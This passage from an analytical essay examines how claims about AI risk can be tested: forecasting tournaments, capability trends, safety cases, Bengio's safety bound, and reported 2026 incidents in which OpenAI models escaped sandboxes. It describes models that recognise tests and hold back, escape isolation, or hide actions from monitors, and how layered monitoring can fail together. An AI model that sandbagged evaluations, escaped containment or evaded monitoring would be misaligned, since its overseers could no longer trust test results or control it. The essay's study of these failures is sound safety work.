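Several claims in the dispute are refutable today. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a bad analogy for training because evolution could influence behaviour only through genes, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They conclude that "you do get what you train for". A critic on the forum replied that developers guide those adjustments with a simple measure of success, which gives them much less control than the number of connections suggests. The two sides could settle part of this by experiment. Each would look at how developers trained a new model and, before anyone tests it, predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. If people who know the training can't predict the behaviour, Barnett and colleagues are wrong about present systems.

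Todd argues that training an AI to pursue long-term goals will teach it to preserve itself, because it can achieve almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. If so, a model trained on long tasks should resist shutdown more often than one trained on short tasks. Researchers could test this safely by training one copy of a model on each kind of task, removing stories about rebellious machines from the data for both, and measuring how often each resists shutdown in a simulation. If the copy trained on long tasks resisted no more often, this would count against an important part of the case for catastrophe. If it resisted much more often, human drives learned from fiction would not explain the difference.

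Iteration is testable in the same limited way. After developers repair a fault, other people can check whether the repair holds in the next, more capable model and in situations the developers never saw. No single failure would refute the hope that some later repair will work, but that hope would become much less reasonable if repairs kept failing whenever the models improved.

None of these results could refute the book's thesis, because no one can test it until someone builds a superintelligence. Forecasts with a date can't be tested before that date. The results should still change how confident people are in the thesis, because it depends on the claim that training produces unpredictable goals. Other claims need restating before any result could count for or against them. "Some future AI will cause a catastrophe" needs a date and a definition of catastrophe. "It is easy to make AIs nice"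 needs a failure rate and the kind of situation it covers, and "human drives" and "alien drives" each need an example of behaviour that would count against them. Andreessen needs to say what a machine would have to do for him to agree that it had a goal.

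## How can rival AI forecasts be compared before their dates arrive?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until then, but people who disagree about 2100 may also expect different things by 2030. Comparing their shorter-term forecasts helps only if people can forecast AI at all, which some of Popper's followers deny.

### Can anyone predict discoveries?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against Marxists and others who claimed to know the laws of historical development. He said that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. He supported the second premise by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who had known in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have made the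 discovery. *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that Popper didn't regard this remark as a proof. In 1982 he published a proof meant to show that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, goes further and denies that a good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. The blog *Noah's Notes* quotes him and gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the most important laws. Quantum mechanics and relativity followed within a few years.

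Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who draw on both Popper and Deutsch, argued this side in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), a podcast about the probability of AI catastrophe. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani relies mainly on Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they know a law and know that the conditions it requires will hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought such predictions work over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, and that human society isn't one of them. A trend holds only while the conditions behind it last, which is why a child who is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two years won't be fifty feet tall at fifty.

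Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute had pointed out that people also make long-range forecasts about the climate. He thought that forecasting AI is harder but not a different kind of problem. Masrani replied that climate forecasts use physical laws. Those laws can be used to predict how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but not how much people will emit, because emissions depend partly on what people invent.

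Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but we don't know now, then of course we don't know it. But we can still know other things about the future. For example, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

This objection seems right. Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but a person can predict that a computer program will pass a mathematics exam by a certain year without knowing how its designers will manage it. Popper also said that his argument leaves room for predicting that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". The forecast "if companies keep increasing the computing power they use at this rate, models will pass this exam by 2028" is a prediction of this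 kind, though it is only as good as the reason for connecting computing power with exam results.

Deutsch's claim about probabilities would exclude more forecasts, on both sides. Someone confident that AI will stay harmless until 2100 is also predicting what people will discover, or fail to discover, by then. But people can check the claim, at least over short periods, by collecting probabilities for outcomes that depend on new knowledge and seeing whether some forecasters do better than others.

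### Are probabilities of catastrophe only guesses?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more specifically to using probabilities of human extinction from AI to inform public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers from the same city, but nothing much like extinction from AI has happened. The second is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how size relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory about AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures "feelings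 dressed up as numbers". They don't object to such figures as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a hunch.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). According to a summary posted with her reply, probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can record who turns out to be accurate about AI progress.

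Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't help us judge someone's forecasts of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. By this measure, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better one would have the better score.

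But the total score is a poor place to look for this fault. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and each really has a probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If her figures had been right, the probability of that would have been only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a few hundred forecasts are enough to suggest that her 1% is too high. Checking her forecasts of ordinary rare events can't show whether she is also wrong about AI, however. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record would be no reason to believe her.

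They also suspect that forecasters with a wide range of estimates will report the high end, because some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens. This is less of a bias than it sounds, because correctly averaging the estimates can also give a figure near the high end. If someone thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her probability for the event should be the average of the two, about 0.5%, which is half her highest figure and about 5,000 times her lowest.

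Their worry about who volunteers is more serious. People who already fear AI may be more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, and election results can't show that such a group is wrong about AI.

### The tournament of 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor took their main example from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they considered the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on a particular risk or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting things like elections and wars. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how participants went through four stages and had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

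The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. Four months of discussion changed little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of being proved wrong about a date so far away. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits the second explanation. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

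By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned the performance of AI systems. MATH is a set of competition problems in mathematics, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to the actual result, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

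| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further from the truth every time. If the first three results were independent, we could multiply their ratios to get the likelihood ratio for all three together:

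2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 17.

Someone who had been undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would then give the experts odds of 17 to 1.

The results are not independent, because all three depend on how fast language models improved. A superforecaster who learned in 2023 that models were doing surprisingly well on MATH should at once have raised her forecast for MMLU, so the second surprise would have told her less than the first. We can work out what happens in the extreme case. The probability of all three results together can't be greater than the probability of the least likely one, which was 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters. If each group thought the results would come together whenever possible, the ratio is

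21.4/7.2 ≈ 3.

The evidence favours the experts by between about 3 to 1 and 17 to 1, if the two groups saw the results as connected to a similar degree. The study didn't measure how connected they thought the results were, so we can't narrow the range.

Even 3 to 1 may give the experts too much credit for understanding AI. On climate technology, the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts who tend to expect fast progress in their own field would have been closer on AI and further off on climate technology, whether or not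 they understood either field.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, a result that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also emphasizes. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a formula that predicted no change, or one that continued the existing trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

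This is awkward for Deutsch because the AI results depended on inventions nobody had made in 2022, yet one group gave them probabilities two or three times higher than the other did. However, four related successes are not much evidence of skill, and he could fairly point out that even the experts considered each result unlikely.

The organizers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. But for AI and the other long-run risks, the correlation between a participant's accuracy and her estimate of the risk was close to zero, so neither side can cite its general forecasting record as a reason to be believed about extinction. The AI results could still be relevant to the risk, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, though someone can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

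One of the questions to be answered in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

### Looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the institute asked people who disagreed about AI to find the most useful questions themselves. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which they later published in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

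Each side had 11 participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

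Their main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The organizers scored each question by how much a person could expect its answer to change her forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which provides the study's data and code, Eve gives a 3% probability of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her 3% would stay the same either way, so the question scores zero for her.

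One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, or a similar organization that tests AI models, would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The invented figures below, for one person from each side, show how the scoring works.

| Person | Chance of such a finding by 2030 | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
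| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 40% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

A simple score is the average size of the change. For the concerned person it is

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 percentage points.

An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would change her forecast by 80 points with probability 0.2 and by 20 points with probability 0.8, an average of 32 points. So the crux is 15% as informative to her as the oracle, and the same calculation gives the same figure for the sceptic. In the real study, at least half of each group had a question that was at least 5 to 10% as informative as an oracle.

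That is a respectable score for a single question, but the cruxes would barely bring the two sides closer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the best cruxes would on average close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The invented figures illustrate one reason. If testers find dangerous abilities, both people become more worried, and the gap grows from about 20 points to nearly 26. The sceptic's estimate more than doubles but rises only slightly in percentage points. The gap narrows only if testers find nothing, because the concerned person then becomes less worried.

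There is also a limit on how far anyone can expect to be persuaded. A consistent person's present confidence is the average of what she would think after each possible result, weighted by how likely she considers each one. If a sceptic at 0.12% admits that some result would raise her to 20%, and gives that result a probability p, then

p × 0.20 ≤ 0.0012, so p ≤ 0.006.

She must think there is at most a 0.6% chance of ever seeing it. A list of cruxes ranked by their average effect will therefore leave out the results that would persuade her most. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking separately for these "red and green flags", which would change one side's mind a lot if they occurred.

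The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Neither group gave much weight to the economic effects of AI in the next few years, or to many of the abilities that people usually argue over. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

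At the start of the project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the change. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

The two groups were much closer on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% probability that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping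 the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045, while the median sceptic answered 2450.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. When an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their good predictions, that is some evidence that the argument isn't good enough. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it was strong evidence, but superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions where the world did change slowly, and the same outlook led them to give the gold-medal result only a 2.3% chance.

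### Two curves through the same points

Even if simple trends predict as well as the people in the tournament did, a forecaster still has to choose where a trend begins. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for all the data since 2019 and 88.6 days for the data since 2024. It also gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes.

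After t days, a horizon with doubling time d has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). A year after that release, the two trends give

320 × 2^(365/196.5) ≈ 1,160 minutes, or about 19 hours,

and

320 × 2^(365/88.6) ≈ 5,560 minutes, or about 93 hours.

In working time, 19 hours is about half a week, and 93 hours is more than two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If the 50% horizon grew at that rate, it would reach about 39 hours, which is between the other two estimates.

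The shorter doubling time necessarily fits recent models better because it comes only from them. Akaike's criterion could show whether the improvement in fit justifies the extra adjustable numbers needed for a bend in 2024, but not whether the new rate will last. On Popper's account, a trend continues only while its causes do, so anyone who extends either line should say what they think is causing the trend. If the cause is growth in spending on computing power, for example, a fall in spending should slow the trend, which people could check before the forecast date.

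Measuring the horizon in November 2026 may not show which line was right, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, as its set of tasks contains too few long ones. The faster line crosses that limit after about 140 days, in April 2026, and the slower one after about 310 days, around the beginning of October. From then on, both lines predict a result of "more than 16 hours", so the likelihood ratio of that result is 1.

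The test could therefore separate the two trends most easily for less than six months. METR evaluated an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in March 2026, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives its horizon as at least 16 hours. For the middle of March, the slower trend would have given about 8 hours and the faster one about 13. The result favours the faster trend, though one model at the very edge of what the tasks can measure isn't strong evidence. METR also found that some of its modelling assumptions had made recent horizons look up to 20% too long, but a correction of that size is much smaller than the difference between 8 hours and 16.

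To learn more, somebody has to build and time longer tasks, which is slow and expensive because skilled people must do them first. It would help if rival forecasters agreed on those tasks now. If they wait until they see which models do well, they will also have to argue about whether the tasks were fair.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. In the same month Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organizations are slow to adopt even tools that work well.

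The two sides later published a joint statement showing how much they agreed on, although their forecasts look like opposites. They accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can do, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks soon. So both sides accept much the same conditional prediction, of the kind Popper allowed, and disagree about when its condition will be met.

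This affects what counts as a success for either forecast.

| Observation | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models reach the top scores on existing benchmarks | Expected | Expected |
| Most companies are slow to reorganize their work around AI | Possible, since the fastest changes happen inside AI companies | Expected |
| AI systems take over AI research and make it many times faster by the end of 2027 | Expected | Not expected |

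Counting the correct predictions in *AI 2027* gives it credit for benchmark scores that its rivals also expected. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy is only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The speed of AI research would be the best evidence for comparing the forecasts, but it is hard to measure from outside because the companies doing the research hold most of the data. Company reports that AI writes most of their code don't establish that research has sped up, since faster coding may not lead to faster discoveries.

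*AI 2027* is the easier of the two to refute because its dates are close. If people are still doing most AI research at the end of 2027, that scenario will have failed. Its supporters could reasonably say that they had the sequence of events right and the timing wrong by a year or two, but they should say now how long a delay would make them give up the sequence too. Almost any single year's events would be consistent with a forecast that change will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could make theirs easier to test by naming a speed of adoption, over the next three years for instance, that would be too fast for a normal technology.

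## How can an argument that an AI system is safe be tested?

Developers must decide whether to release an AI model long before anyone knows which forecast was right. One way to justify the decision is to write a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define this in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Such reports are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

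*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A small invented example follows.

- Claim: the model is safe to release because it cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own.
- Evidence: testers told it to break into simulated networks 1,000 times, and it failed every time.
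- Argument: the simulated networks are no harder to break into than real ones, so a model that could break into a real one would have succeeded at least once.

A single successful attempt would refute the claim, just as one white raven would refute "all ravens are black". Failed attempts support the claim only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses.

1. The tests drew out the model's full ability. Better instructions, more time or better tools would not have helped it.
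2. The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.
3. The model behaves in the same way when people are testing it as when they are using it.

A clean result may mean that the model can't do the task, or only that one of these hypotheses is false. This is the Duhem problem again. Le Verrier had a reason to look for a false auxiliary hypothesis because he wanted to keep Newton's theory, but a company that wants to release its model has a reason not to look for one.

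Lee and colleagues add that engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. If a business builds a product on another company's model, that model may also change without notice, so that the test results apply to a version no longer in use. Even an unchanged model may need new tests for a new use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context".

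### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose for now that all three hypotheses are true, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. If the model succeeds at the dangerous task with probability p in each trial, the probability of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

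For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. In Mayo's terms, the claim "at most 0.3%" has passed with a severity of 0.95, but the claim "at most one in a million" has passed with a severity of only 0.001, because 1,000 trials would almost certainly have been clean even if the rate were slightly higher than one in a million. To support the second claim at the 0.95 level, the testers would need about 3 million clean trials and roughly as many different, realistic networks, since repeating the same test 3,000 times on each of 1,000 networks would not give independent trials.

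This bound is useless if the third hypothesis is false, and there is now evidence that it sometimes is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it was able to underperform on purpose.

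If the model always holds back when it recognizes a test, we can learn how it will behave in use only from the tests it fails to recognize.

| Share of the 1,000 trials that the model recognizes | Informative trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

Every row has the same evidence, a thousand failures. The testers can't tell which row they are in by running more tests of the same kind, just as the OPERA team could not have found the loose cable by collecting more neutrinos. They need a separate way to measure recognition. OpenAI has recommended that developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds for blocking them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible, but a model might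 recognize a test without showing it, and then the measured rate of recognition would be too low.

### Arguing by removing doubts

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. In the 2010s John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, which builds the whole case around defeaters. Engineers list every reason they can think of why the claim might be false, then try to eliminate each one. They distinguish doubts about the claim, about the evidence and about the inference from the evidence to the claim. For the model that failed to break into networks, the list might begin as follows.

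| Defeater | What it attacks | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer reports that the model broke into a real network | The claim | An investigation showing that a person did the difficult parts |
| The scoring program may have missed some successes | The evidence | Experts rescoring a random sample of trials by hand |
| The model may have held back because it recognized the tests | The inference | Trials that it can't distinguish from real use |

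Goodenough and his colleagues measured confidence by the number of doubts eliminated, so a case with eight of ten eliminated scores 8 out of 10. They took the idea of learning by elimination from Bacon. The score records progress and isn't a probability. The two remaining doubts may matter more than the other eight, and someone who lists ten trivial doubts and eliminates them all gets a perfect score.

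Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask for more in Assurance 2.0, an approach they set out in 2020. They want the writers of a safety case to search actively for defeaters, keep each one in the document with its answer, and continue until no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision. They also recommend writing a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. Doubts that nobody can remove stay in the document, and somebody has to accept them openly.

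Most of this resembles Popper's approach, since people have to look for refutations of their own view. Engineers can only eliminate doubts that somebody has thought of, which is the same weakness Stanford found in arguments by elimination in physics. But an outsider can spot a missing doubt much more easily from a written list than from a general assurance that the model has been thoroughly tested.

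### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that someone who has to write an argument that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, notice that evidence more readily and interpret doubtful results as evidence of safety. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson thought safety engineers are useful because, unlike everyone else on a project, they aim to find out how the system could cause an accident.

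Her evidence included the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was meant to find such hazards. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the accident for the government, and in 2009 he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave thought the main reason was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

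The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can fail in the way Leveson described. It is weaker evidence that safety cases make people more biased, because a team that was already sure the aircraft was safe might have done any other kind of analysis just as badly. Testing this would require comparing similar projects that used different methods, and there are few good studies of this kind.

The proposed remedies mostly change who makes the argument and what they argue for. Leveson wanted analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for the people who operate the equipment to understand. Bloomfield and Rushby's counter-case gives somebody the job of disagreeing. Renaming the documents probably helps least. A critic whose job is to find faults is also biased, but this bias counteracts that of the people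 who want approval, provided that the critic can see the evidence and somebody has to answer the objections.

### A theorem whose test can only refute it

Some researchers hope to rely less on testing by proving that a dangerous system is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues try this for a proposed system called the Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, would estimate how probable statements are without having goals of its own. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount, even with a guardrail that withholds any answer the Predictor rates as too risky.

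Training starts with a neural network that has random settings and improves its accuracy score. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible networks into bands with nearly the same score and define two quantities.

- R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training starts.
- C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

After training, the share of dangerous networks in each band is then at most C × R. Averaging over the bands can't give more than that, so

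probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If, for example, at most one network in a billion is dangerous to begin with, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common within a band, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is only a few lines long, and the only difficulty is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can directly compute either.

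They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a chatbot severely harms 100 users, and to let this happen the Predictor has to misjudge the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations. If 1% of networks made any given mistake, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But independence matters a great deal, because if one network in a thousand has a single fault that makes it misjudge every conversation of this kind, then R is at least one in a thousand, however many mistakes the harm requires.

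Bengio and colleagues also describe how to test the claim that R is small. Researchers would sample networks before and after training and search for dangerous ones in narrow bands. Finding many in one band would show that the claim is false, but finding none would not certify it. By the rule of three, a thousand clean networks sampled from one band before training would limit R in that band to 0.003. With C at 1,000, the theorem then gives a limit of 3, which tells researchers nothing about the risk because every probability is at most 1. Sampling is also hardest for the networks that matter, those that make good predictions, because networks with random settings almost never do.

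The Duhem problem arises here as well. Dangerous networks found after training would show that C × R is not small, but either factor could be the reason. Even a correct bound would not cover misuse or honest mistakes, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude.

The claim that R is small is a scientific conjecture by Popper's standards, because researchers can state in advance what would refute it. A scientist can work on such a conjecture for years without needing to know whether it is true, but a developer deciding whether to switch on a powerful system needs a positive reason to think it is safe. Popper always denied that surviving tests could provide such a reason.

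### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

OpenAI ran unreleased models in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from other computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, one of these models accessed outside systems. The incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test results may have been accurate, but the test's safety depended on the false assumption that the sandbox would isolate the model.

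*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI tightened isolation and extended its monitoring. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

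The improved isolation also failed on 20 September, when another model in training reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the rest of the month. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, and they work with stored copies of web pages instead, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

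| Period | What the safety of training depended on | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before July | Sandboxes keep the models isolated | Models reached outside systems |
| August and September | Stronger sandboxes keep them isolated, and monitoring catches exceptions | A model reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped the training |
| From October | Training has no live internet access, and agents keep attacking the barriers to find gaps | Outside reviewers reported flaws they had found earlier and had not checked the repairs |

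OpenAI revised its assumption each time, and the latest version satisfies Popper's rule that an amendment should make a system more testable. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now combines several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails.

The layers help less if they tend to fail together. If a sandbox fails 1% of the time and monitoring misses 1% of escapes, one run in 10,000 leads to an undetected escape. But if half of the models that can escape the sandbox can also hide what they are doing, the figure rises to 1% × 50%, or one in 200. This is a realistic worry. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds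 of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, between the second incident and the restart, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not use of the finished model.

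Some of the procedure looks like an answer to Leveson. According to 卜's Chinese report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the people running the training have to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. In effect, the plan specifies in advance a kind of observation that would count against the claim of safety. But the dissenter works for the company and the reviewers are its executives, so outsiders have reason to want to examine the evidence themselves.

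In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they will assess.

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out such subversion.
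3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, people could detect it.

The third claim is about a limited period in one company, so a complete search could verify it, just as it could verify the claim that there is a white raven in this aviary. But a search of the records is complete only if the fourth claim is true. If agents could act without being monitored, as METR and Redwood found, there may have been an attempt that the records don't show. The second claim has the same weakness as the 1,000 clean trials, because a model may recognize the tests. Apollo would do well to report on the fourth claim first.

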